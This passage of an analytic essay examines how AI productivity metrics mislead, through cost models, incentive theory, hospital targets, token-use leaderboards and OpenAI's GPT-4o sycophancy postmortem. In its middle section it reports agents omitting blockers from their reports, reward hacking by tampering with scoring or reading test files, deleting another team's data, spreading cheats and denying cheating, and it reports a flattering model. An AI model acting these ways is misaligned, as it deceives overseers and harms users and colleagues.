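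Both sets of data are observational. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as being under pressure to release quickly, and that pressure could cause breakages. Lower stability also does not prove that the extra changes were not worth having. If a team releases twice as many improvements and has to repair one in ten instead of one in twelve, its users may still be better off. But the data do show that the number of changes is not a measure of useful work. Coding models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the size of these effects could be quite different today.

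A support desk can also move work to its customers. Customers who explain the same problem to an assistant three times, or search a forum for the answer it failed to give, are doing work that the desk used to do, and no timesheet includes it.

### When an agent reports work it has not done

The false refund that Advani describes counts as a finished task although nobody issued the refund. As companies give AI agents longer tasks, the agents' own reports often become the record of what happened.

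In November 2026, OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the safety summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the omission of such obstacles, for example a missing file, "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, make the omissions much less common.

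A throughput metric can be higher when an agent leaves out work without saying so. If an agent has to reconcile 12 monthly accounts and cannot open the file for March, it can reconcile the other 11 and report either that March is missing or that the job is finished. In the second case, the manager counts one more finished job and has no reason to look for the missing month.

An agent may also satisfy the check on its work without doing the work, which researchers call "reward hacking". In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing results on how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The test counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In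 one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It completed the task by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Choosing a different model can therefore remove most of this problem. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's test, is also one of the two models that OpenAI found more likely to leave obstacles out of their reports. A company that chose it for its low cheating rate would still need to check the model's accounts of its own work.

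Cheating can inflate a count of finished tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, each of which asks for a hidden piece of text as proof of success, and audited all 1,518 recorded attempts individually. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The other passes came from methods such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Telling the models not to cheat, and that cheating would count as failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. In four models, though, an instruction made cheating more common.

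A pass by these methods can still be useful outside a test. An employee who finds a published solution to a customer's problem has done the job well, and nobody would mind if an agent did the same. But passes that only satisfy the check, like those that came from reading the test's own files, leave the customer with nothing.

Two further results suggest that such failures may be hard to catch and may come in clusters. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, most would not admit to cheating when asked, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which describes experiments with 20,111 agents, found that 33%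 cheated at once when they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

That last experiment resembles an organization that accepts whatever passes an automatic check, which is often how organizations count finished tasks. A human clerk who cuts corners usually inflates only their own count, but in a team of agents, the whole count could become unreliable within a few rounds.

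### Time savings that people feel

A figure for hours saved, unlike the number of closed cases, often comes from asking people. They have to compare the time they spent on a task with the time it would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of such estimates, though its finding about speed is now mainly of historical interest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

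Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. Waiting for a machine may feel easier than writing code, so they may have mistaken less effort for less time. Less effort is a real benefit to the programmer, but it is different from the time savings shown on the dashboard.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so leaving them out makes the tools look less useful. Programmers from the original study were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered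 it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. The models have improved again since then, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable figure for today's tools. The gap of almost 40 points between the speedup programmers perceived and the measured result is more durable evidence, though it comes from 16 people. A tool that does save time could still save much less, or much more, than its users report.

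The UK government has two evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. In the larger one, about 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or more than 8,600 hours a day in total. The other was at the Department for Business and Trade, which gave out 1,000 licenses from October to December 2024 and published its evaluation in 2025. Most users there were satisfied and reported saving time, especially on writing and summarizing.

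The department also observed some people doing tasks. Copilot users made slides faster, but the slides were less accurate and of lower quality. They analyzed spreadsheet data more slowly than colleagues without Copilot, and less well. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, but it was not designed to measure productivity and collected little data on it, so it could have missed a gain. The observed exercises were also small, and the tool has changed since 2024. Still, the department learned that "time saved" meant something different for an email than for a spreadsheet, a difference that the 26-minute average could not show.

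Hours saved are an input, so even an accurate figure doesn't show whether the time was used well. An employee who saves 26 minutes might use them to answer a backlog of letters, which benefits the public, or to produce slides that nobody needs, which only increases output.

### What a solved problem costs

A company can capture most of these effects in one figure by dividing its total cost by the number of problems solved. Suppose a human can solve a customer's problem for $6, but an AI assistant tries first for $1. If the assistant fails, a human repairs the result for $9 rather than $6, because they must also read the conversation, undo any mistakes and deal with an annoyed customer.

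If *f* is the share of contacts that fail, the average cost is

1 + 9*f* dollars.

This equals $6 when *f* is 5/9, or about 56%. The assistant saves money below that rate and loses money above it. In general, the break-even failure rate is the difference between the human's price and the AI's, divided by the cost of a repair. If the assistant hands over failed tasks without creating extra work, so that repairs cost only $6, the break-even rate rises to 83%.

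So an assistant can fail quite often and still be worth having, as long as the desk notices the failures. An unnoticed failure doesn't get repaired, and the desk's books show it costing no more than a success. The table assumes that each unnoticed failure costs $30, whether the customer loses money and time or the company later pays refunds and loses business.

| Failures that staff repair | Failures nobody notices | Cost per contact that the desk sees | Full cost per contact | Full cost per solved problem |
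|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.80 |
| 40% | 0% | $4.60 | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| 60% | 0% | $6.40 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| 40% | 5% | $4.60 | $6.10 | $6.42 |
| 20% | 20% | $2.80 | $8.80 | $11.00 |

If 5% of contacts fail unnoticed, the assistant stops saving money once staff have to repair 39% of contacts, rather than 56%. In both the second and last rows, the assistant fails 40% of the time. But in the last row half the failures go unnoticed, so the desk records a cost of $2.80 per contact instead of $4.60. Its accounts show a large gain in efficiency, even though the full cost per contact has almost doubled.

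The comparison should also allow for human mistakes, which critics of AI support sometimes leave out. If human staff also left 5% of customers with an unnoticed error, and each error cost the same, their real cost would be $7.50 and the limit for the assistant in the fourth row would return to 56%.

If this desk had T-Tech's results, with about 19% of contacts reaching a human at $9 each, the average contact would cost about $2.70, less than half the human price. If the errors in 9.3% of interactions all went unnoticed and the human staff never erred, the errors would cancel the saving only if they cost more than about $35 each on average. That seems unlikely for questions about a referral program, but it could easily be true for questions about taxes or medicines.

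The calculation usually overstates the AI's savings because it assumes every contact costs a human $6, while an assistant tends to succeed on the easy ones, which cost a human less. Suppose half the contacts are easy and cost a human $3, and half are hard and cost $9, so the average is still $6. The assistant solves all the easy ones and fails on all the hard ones. The formula, which puts a repair at $9, gives an average of $5.50 per contact, a small saving. But if repairing a hard contact costs $3 more than solving it from the start, as in the original example, the repair costs $12 and the average rises to $7. The desk then spends a dollar more per contact than it would without the assistant, even though the assistant solves half of them without help. A company that dismisses staff in proportion to the contacts its AI handles can make the same mistake, and Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both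 had to reverse course after cutting back on human service.

### When higher throughput is real

There is good evidence that AI can raise throughput without making the work less useful. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the workers decided whether to use them. Because workers got access at different times, the study could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

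Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The company counted resolved issues instead of chats, so a worker could not raise the number by ending conversations sooner. If the extra speed had come from bad service, other measures should have worsened, but the share of issues resolved did not fall and customers' ratings stayed about the same. Customers also wrote more politely and asked for a manager less often, which suggests that fewer of them were frustrated.

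The gains were largest for new and less skilled workers, who improved in both speed and quality. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The company had trained the assistant on past conversations, emphasizing those of its best workers, so it probably spread some of their methods to the others.

Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant, unlike the students in Turkey. During outages, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The two results do not necessarily conflict. A student with GPT Base could copy an answer with no immediate consequence if it was wrong, whereas a support worker had to judge each suggestion while a customer waited, and saw within minutes whether it worked. GPT Tutor, which made students do more of the thinking themselves, also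 avoided the harm.

In the cost example, a 15% gain lowers the human cost from $6.00 to about $5.22 per contact. An assistant that works alone can appear to save much more, but helping a human worker keeps a person in the conversation to catch the failures. In the table row with 40% repaired failures and 5% unnoticed ones, the assistant working alone costs 88 cents more per contact than a human with help, assuming the help is free and the human makes no unnoticed errors.

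The study covers only one company and an early model. "Resolved" was the company's own classification, and nobody checked it against what later happened to each customer, so a wrong answer that satisfied the customer would have passed every test the researchers applied. They did have several measures that could have contradicted each other, but on average none did. The most skilled workers, however, became only slightly faster with the assistant, and the quality of their work fell a little. Perhaps they accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written. If so, a company that trains its next assistant on their conversations would be using work that the current assistant has already made slightly worse.

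## How a measure comes to replace the goal

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975) describes a major American insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. The company judged accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint, and also tracked the share of claims paid within two days. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments. When a doctor's statement didn't make clear which of two operations had taken place, writing to ask would have delayed the payment. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" for handling such claims.

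The company's rough satisfaction metric and its throughput metric both pushed the clerks toward the same mistake. At least four different things can go wrong in such cases, and they need different remedies, though people often explain these cases by citing Goodhart's law.

| Explanation | What happens | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned rewards | The organization pays for one thing and hopes for another | Reward what the organization wants |
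| Distorted effort | Employees move effort from tasks nobody measures to tasks that earn a bonus | A weaker bonus, a broader measure or a different division of jobs |
| Corruption under pressure | The measure stops tracking the goal once managers use it to control people | Records kept by somebody with no stake in the result |
| Surrogation | People come to treat the measure as if it were the goal | Several measures, and a part in choosing the strategy |

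All four could occur at the imaginary support desk. A clerk who doubts an answer might send it anyway because the desk pays for speed. Another might stop looking up the refund rules to have more time for closing cases. A third might mark an open case as closed and start a new one when the customer writes back. A manager who has watched the containment rate for a year might sincerely believe that the assistant solves 81% of customers' problems. Of these people, only the third clerk, who falsifies records, is cheating.

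The historian Jerry Muller popularized the term "metric fixation" in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). It is the belief that numbers can replace judgment based on experience, that publishing them makes organizations accountable, and that rewards and penalties tied to them are the best way to motivate people. Metric fixation is better understood as a cause of the four problems than as a fifth problem, because it leads managers to create the rewards and pressure that produce them. It also differs from surrogation, because a manager may know that user ratings do not measure quality and still trust them over an expert's unease, as OpenAI did when it launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

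Kerr thought managers were drawn to objective criteria and to behavior that is easy to see. The clerks had responded sensibly to their rewards, so the remedy was to change the rewards. A later reply, *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), argues that researchers then took this idea too far. They reduced the reward system to incentive pay, assumed that measurement and reward were enough to get the desired behavior, and neglected the other ways companies influence employees.

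### What a bonus for speed can achieve

Kerr's remedy requires the organization to observe what it wants, which is often expensive. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what an employer should do in that case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Employees have several tasks and limited attention. If more effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a bonus for the task the employer can measure draws effort away from the one it can't. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed salary, even though a bonus would raise measured output. The employer can also split the job, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and someone else does the rest.

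George Baker developed a simple model of how much value a poorly matched measure loses, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, works through the algebra. Suppose a clerk puts effort *a*₁ into speed and *a*₂ into correctness, and that correctness matters twice as much:

value = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂

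cost of effort = ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²)

An employer who could observe both kinds of effort would want *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 2, because beyond those levels another unit of effort costs more than it adds. The value is then 5 and the cost is 2.5, which leaves a net gain of 2.5.

Now suppose the employer can observe only speed and pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of it. The clerk chooses *a*₁ = *b* and puts no effort into correctness. The net gain is *b* − ½*b*², which is highest when *b* = 1, where it equals 0.5, or 20% of the attainable 2.5. A bonus of 2 gains nothing, and a larger one produces a net loss, even though speed is valuable.

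The 20% also has a geometric meaning. Draw one arrow for what creates value, (1, 2), and another for what the bonus rewards, (1, 0). The share of attainable value that the best bonus captures is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

(1×1 + 2×0)² / [(1² + 2²)(1² + 0²)] = 1/5

Baker proposed the cosine as a measure of how well the two match, and Budde squares it to get the share of value directly.

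If speed harms value, perhaps because clerks end chats before customers have finished explaining, the first line becomes value = −*a*₁ + 2*a*₂. The net gain from a speed bonus of *b* is then −*b* − ½*b*², which is negative for every positive bonus. The squared cosine is still 20%, but the employer can get that 20% only by charging clerks for speed. An analyst who measured how closely speed and value were related, but ignored the direction, might recommend rewarding speed when the desk should discourage it.

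The same formula gives the value of measuring correctness as well, even with the wrong weights.

| What the bonus rewards | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|
| Speed only | 20% |
| Speed, with correctness at half the weight | 64% |
| Correctness only | 80% |
| Speed and correctness equally | 90% |
| Speed, with correctness at twice the weight | 100% |

Correctness is harder to measure than speed. If the desk checks only a few of each clerk's answers, luck will affect the bonus, and clerks who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept it. Even so, the equal-weight bonus in this example is better than a perfectly precise speed bonus unless the uncertainty removes more than three quarters of the equal-weight bonus's value.

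The 20% figure depends on the assumption that working faster makes it neither easier nor harder to be right. Budde shows that the result can change a great deal when tasks affect each other. Suppose each kind of effort makes the other easier, as when a clerk learns the refund rules by heart and becomes both faster and more accurate. If this lowers the total cost of effort by ½*a*₁*a*₂, the best speed bonus captures 57% of the attainable value. If the two kinds of effort compete and the cost rises by the same amount, the best bonus captures nothing, because the loss in correctness cancels the whole benefit of speed. The first case may help explain why the assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied raised speed without lowering the share of issues resolved, since it gave workers good answers as well as fast ones.

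Real clerks care about getting things right even without a bonus, so the model probably overstates the loss for human staff. An AI system whose training rewards only speed has no such motive to limit the loss.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow as AI improves. They argue that AI makes measurable work ever cheaper, while checking that work still takes human time. Companies will therefore have a private incentive to deploy agents without checking their output, some of which will satisfy "measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent". The model is theoretical, so it explains how this could happen but is not evidence that it is happening.

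In Baker's simpler model, making measured work easier does no harm in itself. If AI cuts the effort that speed requires to a quarter and leaves the effort for correctness unchanged, the attainable gain rises from 2.5 to 4, and the gain from a speed bonus rises from 0.5 to 2. The employer still falls 2 units short of the attainable gain. The loss grows only if the extra speed crowds out correctness, which is a real danger when one reviewer has to check twice as many changes in the same hours.

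### What pressure does to a measure

In Baker's model, the bonus leads to the wrong work but the measure stays accurate, since a clerk who scores well on speed really is fast. A measure can also stop tracking what it used to track. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries looked for monetary statistics that had risen and fallen with inflation, and set targets for them. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, in most cases the relationship broke down once the statistic became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975, but the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

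A measure can stop tracking its goal even when nobody commits fraud. A support desk may find that its containment rate rises and falls with the number of problems it solves, because most customers who don't ask for a human have had their problem solved. If the desk then sets a target for containment, somebody may suggest making the button for a human harder to find. This raises containment, and the software counts it correctly, but the rate is no longer a good indicator of how many problems the desk solves.

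In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell made the related but stronger claim that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor, harming the work itself as well as the indicator's accuracy. Thomas and Uminsky give an example from American schools, where some teachers and principals altered students' test answers after test scores became the main way to judge teachers. When those students moved up to an honest teacher's class, their scores appeared to fall, and that teacher could lose their job as a result.

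A measure can also mislead because of how an organization selects what scores well. Thomas and Uminsky summarize work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart's law into several kinds. One kind, which they call "regressional", can occur without anyone changing their behavior. Suppose that a team tries 20 versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest containment rate. The versions differ in how many problems they solve and how many customers they wear out. If these two factors are independent, follow bell curves, and contribute equally to the variation in containment, then on average only half of the winner's lead comes from solving more problems, and the other half comes from wearing customers out. The team may have chosen the best version, but it will expect twice the improvement it gets.

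AI training makes such selection much more intense. Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a model means adjusting it to score better on a chosen measure, so the measure is the target by definition. A company that trains an assistant on user ratings therefore has a Goodhart problem even if every employee is honest and every user rates sincerely.

### When people forget what the measure stands for

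Surrogation happens in the mind of the person using the measure. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied it in laboratory experiments where people made decisions as managers, with a strategy to pursue and imperfect measures of it. The researchers examined whether participants pursued the strategy or acted as though the measures were the strategy.

*Lost in Translation* (2012) varied how participants earned their pay. Those paid according to a single measure surrogated more than those paid according to several measures of the same strategic goal. One plausible reason is that two scores can conflict, so a manager has to think about what each represents. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) varied whether participants helped choose the strategy. Participants who helped choose it surrogated less than those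 who were simply given one.

The pay result has another possible explanation, since people may pursue a measure because they are paid to and not because they confuse it with the goal. The 2013 result is harder to explain that way, because helping to choose a strategy gives nobody a financial reason to look beyond the measure. These short exercises are good evidence that surrogation exists and that simple changes affect it, but they can't show how strong it is among managers who have looked at the same dashboard daily for years.

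The name of a metric may make surrogation more likely. A manager who reads "resolution rate" may think of resolved problems, whereas Intercom's label "assumed resolved" is a reminder that nobody checked whether the problem was solved.

The Wells Fargo fraud shows how easily people confuse the explanations. The bank measured its long-term relationships with customers by cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Under intense pressure to sell, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Thomas and Uminsky cite the case from an article by Michael Harris and Tayler, which presents it as surrogation. That could be true of executives who saw the sales figures and believed that relationships were improving. But an employee who opens an account that a customer never asked for can hardly believe that the relationship is good. Pressure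 and rewards explain the employee's behavior better, and training on what the bank's strategy meant would probably not have stopped it.

Companies could protect themselves against surrogation by using statistical tests to check whether their measures predict the results they care about. In Christopher Ittner and David Larcker's survey of 157 companies for *Coming Up Short on Nonfinancial Performance Measurement* (2003), only 23% had done extensive work to establish whether improvements in measures such as customer satisfaction or employee turnover led to better results. Those companies had, on average, a return on assets 2.95% higher and a return on equity 5.14% higher than the others.

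The difference in returns may have little to do with the checking. Well-run companies are probably more likely both to check their measures and to make money, and profitable ones can more easily afford analysts. A case in the same article shows more directly how checking can help. A fast-food chain had assumed it needed to reduce turnover among all its employees, but when it analyzed its own restaurants, it found that only turnover among supervisors mattered. Without the analysis, it could have spent years improving a number that had little effect on its profits.

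### Hospital targets that people gamed and that saved lives

The English health service is the best-known test of whether the research so far means organizations should never set targets, because researchers have used it to argue both sides. In the early 2000s, under a system critics called "targets and terror", the government set targets for waiting times, published ratings of hospitals, and threatened the jobs of managers whose hospitals did badly.

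*What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, documented widespread gaming of targets. Thomas and Uminsky summarize the three categories it used, which came from research on Soviet factories. In a "ratchet effect", a manager who could deliver 125% of the plan delivers 105%, so that next year's target does not rise too far. In a "threshold effect", results cluster just inside the target. Ambulance services had to reach the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and some recorded an implausible number of responses just under that limit. In "output distortion", an organization meets the target by neglecting something that nobody measures. Some hospitals, for example, canceled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room.

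The strongest reply comes from economists who looked at what happened to patients. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which is also in the UK but did not adopt the same regime. Waiting times for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers also looked for the side effects that Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or that patients left in worse health.

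*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, 2018) examines a target for hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Hospitals sent home or admitted many patients just before the limit. The researchers estimated how waits would have been distributed without this bunching, and compared patients' outcomes. The target cut the waits of affected patients by about 19 minutes and their mortality by about 14%. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. The evidence suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

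These results depend on assumptions, since Scotland may have differed from England in other ways and nobody can observe how long emergency patients would have waited without the target. But the mortality result is difficult to dismiss as gaming, because a hospital can't hide a death as easily as it can stop the clock early or call a stretcher a bed. The rush before four hours is a clear threshold effect by Bevan and Hood's categories, yet the patients affected by it were more likely to survive.

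Both sides can be right. The gap between the official figures and patients' own reports suggests that hospitals exaggerated, but if the true share of patients seen within four hours rose from, say, 55% to 69%, patients still gained a lot. Evidence of gaming shows that the reported improvement is too large, but finding out whether there was any improvement requires a separate measure.

One way to distinguish the cases is to ask whether people would be better off if the measure improved and nothing else changed. If emergency patients wait less and get the same treatment, they are better off, because waiting is itself dangerous. In Baker's terms, the measure has a large positive weight in the value. If a support desk's containment rate rises but the desk solves no more problems, customers are no better off, and some may be worse off because they couldn't reach a person.

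It also matters whether honest improvement is easier than faking it. English waits were widely agreed to be too long, so hospitals had real improvements to make. A hospital that already saw 97% of patients in time would have found it much harder to gain another point honestly. Finally, the health service had death records that did not depend on the people trying to meet the target. Customers have no such independent record when an AI vendor decides what counts as a "resolution" and earns money for each one.

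### Ranking employees by how much AI they use

By that standard, employees' use of AI looks like a poor target. AI companies measure use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word, and usually charge by the token. If an employee uses more tokens and nothing else changes, the employer just gets a larger bill. Yet in late 2025 and early 2026, several large technology companies ranked or monitored their staff by token use, and some employees responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible.

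An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 workers and listed the top 250 by token use. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, workers used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices for Claude, or about $10,600 per worker. Meta presumably paid much less, but Gergely estimates that the bill could still have exceeded $100 million. Engineers at Meta described agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and one linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. Meta took the leaderboard down soon after the press reported on it.

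An engineer at Microsoft described asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long, and having it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use. The engineer did this to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". This is Kerr's folly (rewarding one behavior while hoping for another) rather than surrogation (mistaking the measure for the goal), because the engineer knew the work was useless, and explaining the metric's purpose again would have changed nothing.

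Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend and let them look up what their colleagues had spent. An engineer there said that many people worked out the average and then used just enough tokens to finish slightly above it. This is the kind of threshold effect that Bevan and Hood found in English ambulance services. If everybody tries to finish slightly above the average, the average keeps rising even though nobody is trying to use the most.

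Amazon's case shows that the pressure can arise without formal rewards. Its leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, its AI programming platform. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that employees ran trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. The company also had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week (heise online, *Too much tokenmaxxing?*). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, eventually asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI" (The Decoder, *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*). Amazon withdrew the ranking, which it said was never "a formal or approved tool" (Halder, *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard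 After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’*).

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous employees. Meta's total shows heavy use, but nobody has published an estimate of what share of the tokens was wasted. One longtime engineer there suspected that the company wanted heavy use because the records could help train its next coding model. If so, the measure was the goal, and the leaderboard worked. This is one person's guess, but it shows how an outsider can misjudge a metric by assuming the wrong purpose.

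The usage rankings also have a reasonable defense. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, was uneasy about Amazon's leaderboard, but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. A company whose staff have never tried a useful tool may want them to use it more, at least for a few months. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending by pointing to an engineer who used tokens worth a full salary and was "5x to 10x more productive". But one example chosen by an executive is weak evidence about the average employee. The engineer may have used so many tokens because the work was going well, and someone who copied only the spending would not become more productive.

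Shopify, which sells software for online stores, seems to have avoided the worst of this. It built a leaderboard in 2025, when many developers were still trying out the tools. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were building, so anyone who had wasted tokens would have had to explain it. Shopify also cut off access when a person's spending suddenly jumped, which caught runaway agents and exposed bugs. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Gergely regards this as a success, although the account comes from the executive in charge. Meta also had the information needed to spot pointless work, since colleagues could read each other's prompts. The main difference is that someone senior at Shopify regularly asked people what they were using the tools for.

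The rankings lost favor once companies saw what the tokens cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' use of AI by June 2026. A consultant at Bain & Company told ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At her example of $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. A cap prevents the most obvious waste, but a manager who judges employees by how few tokens they use will see the savings and miss the useful work they didn't attempt.

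On October 27, 2026, Amazon published revised guidelines for its software engineers. *Amazon to Employees* (Wright, 2026) reports that the guidelines call tokenmaxxing "deeply flawed" and "disconnected from what matters". They emphasize results for customers over the amount of AI used, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). This is essentially Kerr's remedy, but Amazon still measures AI use. Heise online describes a replacement metric called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

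Amazon's new metric is closer to useful work than a token count, since deployed code at least does something. But it is still a throughput metric, and developers may be able to raise it by splitting one change into several. TechTarget's *The AI metrics trap*, an opinion piece by Shopify data engineer Sireesha Pulipati, describes the same problem with pull requests. Teams treated the number of merged changes as a sign of progress and then as the target, while features still shipped late because nobody had noticed early enough that they depended on another team's work. The new metric also requires somebody at Amazon to decide which code is meaningful, a judgment managers could avoid when they counted tokens.

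## Postmortems in which good numbers outweighed warnings

Few companies publish a postmortem explaining why they trusted a misleading metric, but OpenAI did in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that before the launch, the tests looked good and users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought it seemed slightly wrong.

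### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

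OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

The combined model then went through a review with several stages.

| Stage | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
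| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff | "Felt" slightly off to some |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

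OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no stage included a specific test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, which matters because overruling a correct diagnosis is harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion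 never became part of the formal review.

Four employees said that users in the A/B test also returned to the new version more often. But a flattering assistant can raise both satisfaction and usage, so the usage data added little to the satisfaction data.

OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update because of positive signals from users, and finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. Vocal users immediately complained about absurd flattery. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

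The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody can attribute these cases to the April update, which was fully live for only a few days, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. But at the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how often such crises occurred.

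### How much a vague warning is worth

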